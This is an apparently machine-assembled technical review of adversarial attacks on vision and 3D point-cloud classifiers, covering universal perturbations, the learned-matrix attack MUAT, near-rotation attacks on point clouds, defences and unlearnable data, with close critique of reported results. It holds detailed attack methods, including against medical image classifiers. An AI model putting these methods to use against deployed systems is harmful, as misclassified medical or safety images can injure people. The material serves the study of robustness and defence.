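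Gradients can also cancel because the usual attack keeps only the sign of each batch's gradient, as Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*. If a pixel's gradient is 0.70 in one batch and −0.01 in the next, the two steps cancel completely. Liu and colleagues instead sum the gradients of many small batches before taking the sign. On five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their patterns changed 95.93% of labels on average, compared with 82.46% for the original method.

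### What a learned matrix shows about the classifier

In a two-class linear classifier, every g is a multiple of w, so the gradient for T is w times a single row, which is a weighted difference between the average inputs of the two classes. This gradient therefore depends on both w and how the classes differ in the data, while the gradient for an added pattern is just a multiple of w.

For deeper networks, a theorem about training gives part of the answer. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, consider networks trained with weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Let W be the weight matrix of a fully connected first layer. Once training has converged, their result implies that, over the training data,

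average of gxᵀ = −λWᵀW

The two sides of the general relation were highly correlated in tests on networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.0001.

Their subject is how networks learn, but the left-hand side is also the gradient that an attacker starting from T = I would compute. The first step subtracts a multiple of WᵀW from the identity, which shrinks the patterns that the first layer weights most by the largest amount. That first gradient is also likely to be small, because multiplying the input by T has the same effect as replacing W with WT, and training has already adjusted W to keep the loss low. Without weight decay, the gradient would be exactly zero. A matrix attack on a fully converged network would therefore have to rely on later steps or on images from outside the training set.

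### Many classes and dominant labels

A linear classifier with K classes computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. An added pattern changes each class's score by an amount that is the same for every image, so images already assigned to the class whose score rises most stay there. With balanced classes and perfect initial accuracy, an added pattern therefore can't reduce accuracy below 1/K, which is 25% for four classes and 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000. A matrix can reduce it to zero. For example, if the scores have no constant terms, multiplying centred inputs by −0.1 reverses the order of the scores, so the correct class comes last.

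The same algebra predicts that a strong added pattern will push most images into one class. Real networks often behave this way. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal patterns, they drew an arrow from each label to the label the network gave most of its images after they were altered. For GoogLeNet, the arrows formed separate groups, each pointing mostly to one "dominant" label. The researchers suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space.

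Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that explanation on a network that recognises spoken commands in 12 classes. They made ten universal patterns without choosing a target, and in nine cases most of the misclassified recordings were labelled "left" or "unknown". Recordings already in a dominant class almost never changed label, as expected from the linear argument. When they prevented the search from moving towards those two classes, other classes became dominant. The network also labelled all of a million random inputs "silence", which was never a dominant class. This is only weak evidence against the large-region explanation, because random noise may be a poor guide to the regions around real speech.

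Their better-supported explanation is that the network classifies the pattern itself as the dominant class. During the search, the network's confidence that the pattern alone belonged to the dominant class rose together with the share of inputs misclassified as that class (a correlation of 0.91). *FG-UAP* (2022) reports the same match for image classifiers, where the most common label among altered images was the one the network gave to the pattern alone. In a linear classifier without constant terms, a strong pattern b must have this effect, because b adds the same scores to every image that it receives on its own.

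Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared class scores on VGG19, an older image classifier. When they added a universal pattern to an image, the scores resembled those for the pattern alone more than those for the clean image, especially if the pattern was designed to produce a chosen class. They concluded that the images behave like noise added to the pattern. Sun and colleagues found that activity in the deeper layers of networks was concentrated in fewer units for altered images than for clean ones, much as it was for the pattern alone.

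An added pattern can still treat classes differently. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to move one class to a chosen wrong label. Patterns fitted only to that class also moved many images from other classes, so they added a penalty for changing the other classes. On ImageNet, the resulting patterns moved about 73% of the chosen class on average and 14% to 17% of the other images. This is also possible with linear classifiers, because a pattern that lowers only one class's score causes no new errors on images of the other classes.

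### Where the floor fails

The floor does not hold for nonlinear classifiers. Suppose the classifier in the two-input example returned A only when the second coordinate lay between 0 and 2. Adding 1.5 to that coordinate would change 1 to 2.5 and −1 to 0.5, flipping both labels.

Medical classifiers provide a test on real networks. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, used balanced sets of chest X-rays (with or without pneumonia) and retinal scans (four classes). If every image ended up in one class, 50% of the X-rays and 75% of the scans would change label, assuming perfect accuracy beforehand. The table gives the results for patterns limited by Euclidean length, to 4% of an average X-ray's length and 6% of an average scan's:

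| Network | X-ray labels changed (linear limit 50%) | Scan labels changed (linear limit 75%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 49.8% | 72.4% |
| VGG19 | 49.3% | 72.8% |
| DenseNet 169 | 67.6% | 50.3% |
| DenseNet 121 | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| ResNet50 | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 78.0% | 69.6% |
| Inception V3 | 81.7% | 70.2% |

On X-rays, the attacks on the two VGG networks reached almost exactly the linear limit, with nearly all images in one class. The attacks on the other five networks went well above that limit, so a single added pattern was flipping images in both directions. On retinal scans, no attack exceeded 75%, and the attacks on Inception V3 and ResNet50 sent most scans to a single class.

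Curved decision boundaries are a likely reason for the results above 50%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved in 2017 that small universal patterns exist if the boundary bends around many images along the same directions. A step either way along such a direction can change the label, so the sign matters less. They estimated these directions from 100 CIFAR-10 images on LeNet, a small early network. Random patterns built from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images.

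The attacker's objective also affects whether a dominant class appears. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked large networks that turn tissue images into lists of features for other classifiers to use. They chose a pattern that made the features of altered images as different as possible from those of the clean images, without aiming at any label. The pattern caused large drops in accuracy, but the classifier's confidence spread over the wrong classes instead of settling on one.

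A matrix therefore has no guaranteed advantage over an added pattern against a nonlinear network. If it does gain from the mechanism in the shear example, altered images should swap classes instead of gathering in one. The two VGG networks on balanced X-rays would be a good test, since a matrix that changed clearly more than half of those labels would exceed what the added patterns achieved.

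## Learning one matrix that fools an image classifier

Zamichos and colleagues' Multiplicative Universal Adversarial Transformation (MUAT) replaces every image x with Tx, where T is a single matrix learned for the whole dataset. They wanted an attack that misleads a classifier as often as adding a universal pattern does but changes the images less. They suggest it could, for example, protect people's privacy from face recognition on social media.

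### The stated problem and the actual objective

In the problem as stated, the attacker looks for the smallest-norm matrix T that meets three conditions. The classifier must give Tx a wrong label for every image x, the distance between x and Tx must stay below a budget ε, and T must be invertible.

Minimising the norm of T is an odd choice. An additive attack minimises the size of b because b = 0 leaves the image alone. But the smallest matrix is all zeros, which turns every image black. The matching quantity for a matrix is the size of T − I. This makes no practical difference, because the training minimises something else:

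λ · L(Tx, ŷ) + 1 − s(x, Tx)

Here ŷ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and the loss L is small when the classifier gives Tx that label. The similarity s is 1 for identical images, and λ sets the weight of the loss relative to the similarity. The formula no longer includes the norm of T, the budget or the inverse. The similarity term penalizes visible changes but does not limit them.

Zamichos and colleagues call their similarity measure CW-SSIM. That name normally refers to a version of SSIM that is computed on wavelet coefficients and tolerates small shifts better. However, they cite the 2004 paper on ordinary SSIM, so it is unclear which version their loss uses.

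λ works as an exchange rate. For the full matrix on CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes), λ was 0.05, so it was worth giving up 0.05 of similarity to lower the loss by more than 1. The resulting images had an average SSIM of 0.8129. Giving up 0.19 of similarity beats leaving the images alone only if the loss fell by at least 3.7. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that means the wrong label became about 42 times as probable on a typical image, which is easy to achieve.

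The MNIST settings are harder to explain. With λ at 0.005 and an average SSIM of 0.8306, the loss would have to fall by 34, making the wrong label about 6 × 10¹⁴ times as probable. A small network is unlikely to be that confident before the attack. Perhaps the researchers summed the loss over many images, or used a similarity measure in the loss that penalized changes less than the SSIM they reported.

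### Training the matrix

Training starts at T = I, where x and Tx are identical. The similarity is at its maximum there, so its gradient is zero. The first step therefore follows only the classification loss and subtracts a small multiple of gxᵀ from T, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the altered image. Once the images have begun to change, the similarity term counteracts changes that make Tx less similar to x. Each later step multiplies images by the current T, computes both terms, and moves T slightly in the direction that lowers their sum.

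Zamichos and colleagues say that they used the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues in all experiments, with stochastic gradient descent as the optimiser. They probably kept the attack's objective, which combines a target label with a penalty for changing the image, and replaced its optimiser. They do not say how they chose ŷ for each image or how many images they used in each step.

A small training set limits how T can differ from the identity matrix I. The gradient of each term is a column vector times xᵀ, so T − I is a sum of such products, one or more for each training image. Zamichos and colleagues trained the full matrix for CIFAR-100 on only 100 images, so the rank of T − I is at most 100, or 300 if the same T acts on each colour channel separately. T leaves unchanged any part of a new image that is perpendicular to all the training images. The attack still worked on new images,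 probably because photographs share broad patterns of light and dark that 100 examples largely cover.

The diagonal variant learns D numbers instead of D², or 784 instead of 614,656 on MNIST. The saving grows quickly with image size. STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 96 × 96 pixels with three colour channels, or 27,648 values. A full matrix that mixes all of them has about 764 million entries. Zamichos and colleagues define D as height times width, so they may have applied the same matrix of about 85 million entries to each of the three channels.

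### Results on three datasets

Zamichos and colleagues compared both variants with two additive attacks. They tried to bring all four attacks to a similar accuracy and then compared the quality of the altered images. One additive attack was the original universal perturbation (UAP) of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The other was SGD-UAP, from *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* by Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019). SGD-UAP updates the pattern by gradient steps on batches of images and caps the change to each pixel.

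| Dataset and clean accuracy | Attack | Training images | Accuracy after attack | MSE | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 97.73% | MUAT, full | 60,000 | 5.91% | 0.0315 | 0.8306 |
| | MUAT, diagonal | 300 | 9.12% | 0.0997 | 0.806 |
| | UAP | not given | 12.5% | 0.1011 | 0.2499 |
| | SGD-UAP | not given | 11.35% | 0.0206 | 0.4030 |
| CIFAR-100, 62.87% | MUAT, full | 100 | 15.78% | 0.0935 | 0.8129 |
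| | MUAT, diagonal | 1,050 | 14.98% | 0.0642 | 0.8584 |
| | UAP | not given | 17.58% | 0.7958 | 0.3106 |
| | SGD-UAP | not given | 14.85% | 1.0340 | 0.2132 |
| STL-10, 77.58% | MUAT, full | 1,050 | 19.87% | 0.0383 | 0.6219 |
| | MUAT, diagonal | 5,000 | 21.17% | 0.0244 | 0.773 |
| | UAP | not given | 21.98% | 0.2208 | 0.0934 |
| | SGD-UAP | not given | 21.8% | 0.2079 | 0.1956 |

On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, both variants had an MSE 5 to 16 times lower than the additive attacks at roughly the same accuracy. On MNIST, SGD-UAP had the lowest MSE of the four, about a third lower than that of the full matrix, so the claim of less noise does not hold for MSE on that dataset. MUAT had better SSIM scores on all three datasets.

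The diagonal variant did better than the full matrix on both measures for the two sets of photographs. The full matrix can learn any diagonal matrix, so with the same objective and perfect training it could not do worse. But Zamichos and colleagues gave the variants different values of λ and different learning rates, and they gave the full matrix fewer images in both cases. They suggest that having more parameters gives MUAT a significant advantage on STL-10. Their own table is evidence against this, since the diagonal variant has exactly as many parameters as an added pattern and produced the cleanest images.

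### Why the similarity scores favour MUAT

MUAT's training loss includes a term that rewards high similarity. Co and colleagues describe no such term for SGD-UAP, which only caps each pixel's change, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise limit only the size of the pattern. Zamichos and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity term is the main reason for MUAT's better SSIM scores. They didn't report testing whether multiplication also helps, which they could have done by learning an added pattern b with the same objective, replacing Tx with x + b.

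A second reason is that most of each MNIST image is black, and SSIM is very sensitive to faint patterns on a flat background. Suppose an attack adds 8 levels to half the pixels in a black window and subtracts 8 from the rest. After clipping, every pixel in the window is either 0 or 8. A person would hardly notice the change, but the window's SSIM is about 0.23. A diagonal matrix leaves black pixels black, so the same window would score 1. An added pattern that covers the whole image therefore scores badly on MNIST even within the usual budget of 8/255.

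### The scale of the noise

Zamichos and colleagues state that their MSE values range from 0 to 1, but they report 1.0340 for SGD-UAP on CIFAR-100. Their value of 0.7958 for UAP on the same dataset is also hardly possible, because a mid-grey pixel can change by at most half the range, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

The MNIST figures also look strange on that scale. Replacing every digit with a black image would give an MSE of about 0.11, and the diagonal variant's MSE is 0.0997. A diagonal matrix leaves the black background unchanged, so to produce that much error it would have to erase most of the strokes or brighten them far beyond white. Erasing them is hard to reconcile with an SSIM of 0.806.

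Many systems standardise pixel values by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If Zamichos and colleagues measured MSE on standardised pixels, values above 1 are possible, which would explain the figures for both datasets. The standard deviation of CIFAR-100's pixels is about 0.27 of the range, so an MSE of 1.0340 would become about 0.075 on the ordinary scale, a typical change of 27% of the range. If they also multiplied the standardised pixels by T, the attack was affine on the original scale and could change black pixels after all.

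If the errors within each dataset share a scale, they can still be compared, but whether the changes are small depends on what that scale is. Taken as stated, the full matrix's MSE of 0.0315 on MNIST corresponds to a typical change of 18% of the pixel range, or about 45 levels out of 255. If the MSE refers to standardised pixels, the typical change is about 5.5%. Both are above the limit of 8/255 (3.1%) per pixel that is conventional for colour photographs, which caps the MSE at 0.00098. Researchers often allow larger changes on MNIST, but a typical change of 18% would still be plainly visible.

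### Additive attacks can do much better

The additive attacks in the comparison were probably badly tuned. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a single added pattern to attack a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They kept the pattern within 8/255 and updated it 2,000 times with the Adam optimiser. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 6.6%. On a larger network, a Wide-ResNet, it fell from 81.9% to 5.4%.

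Zamichos and colleagues' SGD-UAP pattern left an accuracy of 14.85% on the same dataset. Its MSE was about 1,000 times the maximum that Benz and colleagues allowed, or about 75 times if the figure refers to standardised pixels. The diagonal variant of MUAT, the least noisy attack in Zamichos and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, had an MSE 65 times that maximum on the stated scale, or about 5 times after correcting for standardisation. It also left a higher accuracy than Benz and colleagues' pattern.

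The networks differ, so these ratios are only rough. Zamichos and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20, which is much smaller despite its higher number and may react differently to noise. But the gap is large, and SGD-UAP was also effective in its original tests. Co and colleagues allowed changes of at most 10 levels, which caps the MSE at 0.0015, and cut the accuracy of a ResNet50 on ImageNet from 76.13% to 7.50%. They fitted the pattern to the same 50,000 images on which they tested it, so accuracy on new images might have been somewhat higher.

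Zamichos and colleagues give the number of training images, the learning rate and λ for MUAT, but no settings for either additive attack. Their results therefore show only that MUAT can produce cleaner images than the two additive attacks as they ran them, which may not have been well tuned.

### A baseline that may answer "one" every time

SGD-UAP reduced accuracy on MNIST to 11.35%. A classifier that labels every image "one" would get exactly the same score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017, *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions*).

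This suggests that the added pattern pushed every image into a single class, though that is an inference from one number. A coincidence is possible but unlikely, because only ten of the about 400 possible scores between 8.5% and 12.5% match the share of some digit. Universal patterns also often push images into a single class. When Benz and colleagues added one to the images in CIFAR-10, accuracy fell for every class except "bird".

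The full matrix reduced accuracy to 5.91%. Labelling every test image "five", the rarest digit, would still give an accuracy of 8.92%, so the matrix must have sent images to more than one wrong class. The attacker's target label ŷ probably varied between images. The diagonal variant reduced accuracy to 9.12%, just above the share of fives, so it may have made the classifier give nearly every image the same label.

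These figures are the best hint in the experiments that a matrix can do something an added pattern cannot. Added patterns can reduce the accuracy of a linear classifier without bias towards any digit only to about 10%, and the two additive attacks stopped at 11.35% and 12.5%. However, the network has a hidden layer, so this limit is not strict and a better pattern might get below it. Zamichos and colleagues report only overall accuracy, without a table of true labels against predicted ones, which would show whether the matrix made digits swap classes.

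A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 1% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on STL-10. All four attacks left accuracy well above those levels, so this floor can't explain any difference between the attacks on these two datasets.

If the SGD-UAP pattern made the classifier assign every image to one class, adding more noise in the same direction would not have lowered accuracy further. A weaker version might also have lowered accuracy to 11.35%, and the MSE of 0.0206 would then overstate how much noise the additive attack needed.

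### What nobody has tested

All three networks were small. The MNIST classifier had one hidden layer of 500 units and about 400,000 weights. ImageNet networks usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. A full matrix for images of that size would have about 22.7 billion entries and take up about 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while an added pattern or a diagonal matrix would need only 150,528 numbers. The diagonal matrix is therefore the only matrix variant that could easily be scaled up, unless the attacker restricts the full matrix in some other way.

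Zamichos and colleagues did not test whether a matrix learned on one network also fools another. Patterns added to images often fool networks other than the one they were made for. A pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels given by five other networks. Co and colleagues' pattern for ResNet50 raised the error rate to 92.5% on that network, 68.2% on VGG19 and 59.3% on DenseNet121. These rates include the roughly one quarter of images that the networks already got wrong. A matrix can fit a network's peculiarities more closely than a pattern can, which could make it transfer less well.

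They also report a single result for each attack, with no repeated runs. Repetition matters most for the full matrix on CIFAR-100, because a different set of 100 training images could have produced a different matrix. It would also help show whether small differences in accuracy, such as the 1.3 points between the two variants on STL-10, are due to chance.

None of the networks had a defence. Benz and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks almost immune to universal added patterns that stay within a budget of 8/255. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 against image-specific attacks fell only from 56.2% to 54.7%. Their own method, which trains with a separate added pattern for each class, gave 70.3% accuracy on clean images and 68.2% under attack. These results provide little evidence about a matrix that makes larger changes. The network trained against image-specific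 attacks should also resist any matrix that stays within the same budget, since an image-specific attack could make the same change to any single image.

Zamichos and colleagues compared the learned matrix only with additive attacks, leaving out the flow-field attack from *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*. That attack limits pixel movement and noise separately, so including it would have required a common measure of visible change.

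### Work since 2022

Zamichos and colleagues published MUAT as a six-page paper at MLSP, a conference on machine learning for signal processing. No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the experiments, extend them to larger networks or test a defence against the attack.

Research on universal attacks has continued, mostly with added patterns. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) trains its patterns on either 500 or 10,000 images, then tests them on five ImageNet networks and on transfer between those networks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) looks for a pattern that makes many networks recognize a chosen concept. During training, it randomly transforms each altered image and covers parts of it with rectangular patches so that the pattern does not depend on fine details.

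*LAMP* (2026) attacks multimodal language models that answer questions about several images at once. The attacker adds patterns to two of the images and trains these patterns to make correct answers less likely, push the model's internal activity away from its normal state, and weaken the links between each image and the text that refers to it by number. The attacker could in principle train a matrix for the same goals, because training a pattern or a matrix requires only the gradient at the altered image.

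*Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026), a paper on faulty sensors, multiplies input values by individual factors to represent fluctuating sensor gain, fading radio signals and badly calibrated cameras. These factors are not trained against a classifier.

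## Learning a matrix that stays close to a rotation

A matrix that transforms a 3D object can be much smaller than one that transforms an image. Laser scanners and depth cameras record objects as point clouds, which are lists of points with three coordinates each. An attacker can multiply every point by the same 3 × 3 matrix A, which has nine entries however many points there are. For a cloud of 2,048 points, the full transformation matrix T acts on 6,144 coordinates and has 2,048 copies of A along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

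Using one matrix for every point keeps much of the object's shape. Straight edges stay straight, flat surfaces stay flat and parallel lines stay parallel, so the object can turn, stretch or lean but can't tear or crumple. The matrix A also has only nine entries, so an observer can usually work it out from one object and its altered version.

In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) learned a separate matrix A for each object to fool point-cloud classifiers. They wanted A to stay close to a rotation because rotating an object, such as turning a chair on its side, doesn't change what it is.

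### What the penalty measures

Rotations and reflections are orthogonal matrices, so they satisfy AᵀA = I. Zhao and colleagues penalise the spectral norm of AᵀA − I, which equals the largest value of

| ‖Ax‖² / ‖x‖² − 1 |

over all non-zero vectors x. This is the largest relative change that A makes to any squared length. If the penalty is δ, no length grows by more than a factor of √(1 + δ) or shrinks by more than a factor of √(1 − δ), and at least one direction reaches one of these limits.

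A chair 100 cm tall, 50 cm wide and 50 cm deep becomes 113 cm tall and 42.5 cm deep if A multiplies its height by 1.13 and its depth by 0.85. Its squared height grows by 28% and its squared depth shrinks by 28%, so the penalty is 0.28.

The penalty is zero for a rotation by any angle. For example, a 90-degree rotation has no penalty even though it moves a point one unit from the axis by 1.41 units, which is also the spectral norm of A − I. The penalty does change with size, so enlarging the chair by 13% gives a penalty of 0.28 even though its shape stays the same. A is guaranteed to have an inverse if the penalty is below 1. A penalty above 1 means that A stretches the shape in at least one direction, because a squared length can't shrink by more than 100%.

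### Finding a rotation, then adjusting the matrix

The first stage, Thompson Sampling Isometry (TSI), looks for a pure rotation that fools the classifier. It describes a rotation by three angles, one for each axis, and divides each angle's range into four intervals, which gives 64 regions. For every region it counts how many rotations have succeeded and failed, and turns the counts into a probability distribution over the region's true success rate. Each round then has four steps:

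1. Draw a random success rate from every region's distribution.
2. Pick the region with the highest draw.
3. Choose three angles at random within that region and rotate the object.
4. Run the classifier and add one to the region's successes if the label is wrong, or to its failures if it is right.

Both counts start at 1, so a region with eight successes and two failures has an estimated success rate of 9/12, or 75%. An untested region sometimes produces the highest draw, so the search continues to try new regions. The counts carry over from one object to the next. The attacker needs only the classifier's output, not its gradients.

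The second stage does need gradients. Combined Targeted Restricted Isometry (CTRI) first runs TSI for up to 50 rotations. If none succeeds, it takes the one that gave the correct class the lowest probability and adjusts all nine entries by gradient descent on

σ(AᵀA − I) + λ · g

Here σ is the spectral norm. The target is the class with the second-highest score, and g is how far its score is below the highest score among the other classes, or zero once the target leads. The attack stops when the model first outputs a wrong label or after a set number of steps.

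### Success with unrestricted rotations

Zhao and colleagues attacked four networks trained on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. During training, the networks had seen objects turned around the vertical axis but not tipped over. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified objects that each attack made the network misclassify, with up to 1,000 gradient steps for the learned matrix:

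| Network | One rotation | Up to ten rotations | Learned matrix | Matrix learned on another network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 92.69 | 98.28 | 100.00 | 95.04 to 95.76 |
| PointNet++ | 83.74 | 95.66 | 98.88 | 86.61 to 93.34 |
| DGCNN | 79.57 | 97.33 | 99.45 | 80.62 to 85.68 |
| RS-CNN | 85.68 | 96.81 | 99.33 | 85.40 to 93.11 |

The learned matrix gains only 1.7 to 3.2 points over ten rotations, and some of that gain may come from trying up to 50 rotations first. Zhao and colleagues give the average penalty with and without the objects whose penalty was zero, and the two averages imply that only about 1% to 4% of objects needed any stretching.

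A matrix learned on another network fools the target network at most 9.6 points more often than a single sampled rotation does, and in one case slightly less often, although they describe the attack as transferring strongly between networks.

These networks fail on tipped-over objects even without an adversarial search. *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for networks trained on rotations around only one axis. When tested on random rotations around any axis, PointNet's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 19.6% and DGCNN's from 92.2% to 20.6%.

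### Success within 2.81 degrees

The learned matrix matters much more when the attacker may turn the object only slightly. Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack on PointNet with smaller ranges for the three starting angles:

| Range of each angle | Rotations alone | Learned matrix | Mean penalty | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±45° | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.443 |
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.003 | 1.460 |
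| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% | 0.037 | 1.406 |
| ±5.63° | 18.0% | 98.2% | 0.178 | 1.833 |
| ±2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% | 0.287 | 2.605 |

As the range shrinks, rotations stop working and the penalty rises. At ±2.81°, the mean penalty is 0.287, which corresponds to an object becoming 13% longer or 16% shorter in some direction. Excluding objects that were not stretched, the mean is 0.356, which corresponds to 16% longer or 20% shorter. The largest penalty was 2.605, for an object that the matrix made 1.9 times as long in some direction.

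Zhao and colleagues call this range of rotation "imperceptible", which may be true of the starting angle but doesn't describe the whole change. A person would probably still recognise a chair that is 13% too tall, so the attack exposes a real weakness. However, the difference would be easy to see next to the original.

The final angle may exceed 2.81 degrees. The limit applies to each axis separately, so the starting rotation can reach about 4.9 degrees in total. The gradient steps can then turn the object further, because rotation doesn't increase the penalty. Zhao and colleagues don't report the final angles. The comparison also uses a random search for rotations but a gradient search for matrices, and a gradient search restricted to small rotations might succeed more than 5.5% of the time.

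Stretching is still the more likely cause of most of the successes. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) describes a way to prove, for ranges of up to ±3° on all three axes, that a PointNet gives an object the same label under every rotation in the range. No rotation in Zhao and colleagues' smallest range can succeed against an object with such a proof.

### The penalty may have restrained very little

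The printed objective is inconsistent with the size of the stretches. In one example, PointNet labels a staircase "stairs" with 99.91% confidence. After an attack with a penalty of 0.2033, it labels the staircase "person" with 72.66% confidence. Since λ was 0.001, g would have to fall by more than 203 to offset that penalty. It couldn't have fallen that far, because g can't go below zero and 99.91% confidence means that the original staircase's leading score was only 7 to 11 ahead of the second.

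Zhao and colleagues call λ the "penalty coefficient", so perhaps their program multiplied the penalty by λ instead of g. In that case the penalty had almost no influence, and the stretches stayed moderate mainly because the attack stopped at the first wrong label. The unrestricted attack's results fit this explanation. When its limit rose from 50 to 1,000 steps, the average non-zero penalty rose from 0.006–0.033, depending on the network, to 0.114–0.331.

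### Training on rotated objects

Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that rotates each training object at random with probability p. When p was between 0.1 and 0.3, PointNet's accuracy stayed near 90% and TSI's success rate fell to around 80%. When p was 1, accuracy averaged 69.47%. CTRI's success rate stayed high throughout.

Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, trained on the most damaging rotations they could find instead of random ones. Their attack uses gradients to adjust the three angles, and at each step it turns the object around the axis that affects the loss most. The result is always a pure rotation, whereas they point out that CTRI can deform the object. They stored the angles by class and reused them on other objects of the same class.

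PointNet trained this way correctly classified 85.5% of clean objects, compared with 76.7% after training on random rotations. Across three networks, TSI's success rate fell from 90–97% to 3–10%, and CTRI's fell from about 98–99% to 5–11%.

Those figures probably overstate the protection. The success rates for undefended networks are identical to those Zhao and colleagues got with only two rotations for TSI and seven gradient steps for CTRI. If Wang and colleagues used the same settings on their defended networks, CTRI probably stretched the objects very little. Wang and colleagues' own attack also looks weak against the defended networks. All three were more accurate on adversarially rotated objects than on randomly rotated or clean ones, which shouldn't happen if the attack finds the worst rotation.

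### Networks that ignore rotation

Much recent work instead designs networks whose answer doesn't depend on orientation. Hu and colleagues build theirs on dot products between points, which rotations leave unchanged. For a general matrix A and two points u and v,

(Au)·(Av) − u·v = uᵀ(AᵀA − I)v

and the size of this difference is at most the penalty times the lengths of u and v. The attacker's penalty therefore also limits how much the matrix can change the dot products that such a network uses. With a penalty of 0.287, a dot product can change by up to 29% of the product of the two lengths.

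Hu and colleagues' network was 91.4% accurate on arbitrary rotations, even when trained on rotations around only one axis. They did not test it against a learned matrix. Any A with a positive determinant is a stretch followed by a rotation. A rotation-invariant network responds only to the stretch, which leaves the attacker with six useful numbers instead of nine.

Designing networks to ignore rotation has often made them more sensitive to noise. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, compared ten networks on subsets of ModelNet40 and four other collections. When they added strong random noise to ModelNet40 objects, RIConv++, which ignores rotation by design, was 30.3% accurate, compared with 84.7% for DGCNN. Much of this weakness came from the training, as RIConv++ reached 83.0% after they retrained it on rotated, noisy and partly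 hidden objects with a loss that rewarded similar internal features for each object and its altered copies.

Training ordinary networks on enough rotated objects can make them nearly insensitive to rotation, but it lowers their accuracy on clean objects. When Chowdhury and colleagues widened the range of training rotations to ±270° on each axis, DGCNN's clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.7%. PointMLP, the best of the five ordinary networks they retrained, stayed within 6.7 points of RIConv++ at every angle they tested.

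Chowdhury and colleagues took another approach, turning each object to a standard orientation before classifying it by aligning the directions in which its points spread most with fixed axes. Accuracy then hardly varied with rotation, but the average clean accuracy of the five ordinary networks fell from 91.3% to 73.7% because they had not trained on objects in that orientation. An attacker may also be able to exploit this method. If a chair is about as wide as it is deep, a slight stretch can change which of those two directions has the greater spread and turn the aligned chair by 90 degrees.

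*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) instead picks the orientation in which the network is most confident. With an ordinary network such as DGCNN, this makes the output independent of the object's rotation.

### Defences against stretching

Protection against rotation doesn't necessarily extend to other transformations. *RobustPointSet* (2020) found that two networks designed to ignore rotation withstood it but had high error rates on other transformations.

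Some guarantees cover shearing, in which an object leans to one side. *TPC* (2022) guarantees that a classifier's label won't change under rotation, shearing or twisting around a fixed axis, as long as the size of the transformation stays below a computed limit. Its shear has two parameters, so it covers only a small part of the transformations possible with a 3×3 matrix with nine free entries.

*Beyond Defenses* (2026) trains classifiers to use features of an object's surface and to respond consistently to small changes. Across five networks and a range of attacks, this improved robustness by an average of 20.02 points on ModelNet40 and 8.83 points on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned real objects. Adding outlier removal, a common defence that deletes isolated points, often improved results further. Outlier removal alone should do little against a learned matrix, because the matrix moves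 neighbouring points together.

Chowdhury and colleagues' results for random shears are the closest recent evidence on stretching, since a shear is also a 3 × 3 matrix. The ten networks averaged 90.3% accuracy on clean objects and 79.4% on sheared ones. Training on rotated, noisy and partly hidden objects lowered accuracy on sheared objects by another 5.6 points, or by 1.1 points with the additional loss.

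## Class-wise transformations that spoil training data

The attacks described so far alter the input to a trained model. To make data unlearnable, its owner alters the images before publishing them. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect images and video, people should still be able to use the altered images, but models trained on them without permission should perform poorly on clean images.

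The owner does this by making the training images easier to classify. Suppose every image has two equal pixels, and cats are usually brighter than dogs, with some exceptions. The owner multiplies the first pixel by 1.1 in every cat image and by 0.9 in every dog image. The first pixel is now brighter than the second in every cat image and darker in every dog image, so a model can classify the training set perfectly by comparing the two pixels, without learning that cats are usually brighter. In clean images the two pixels are equal, so comparing them doesn't help the model distinguish cats from dogs.

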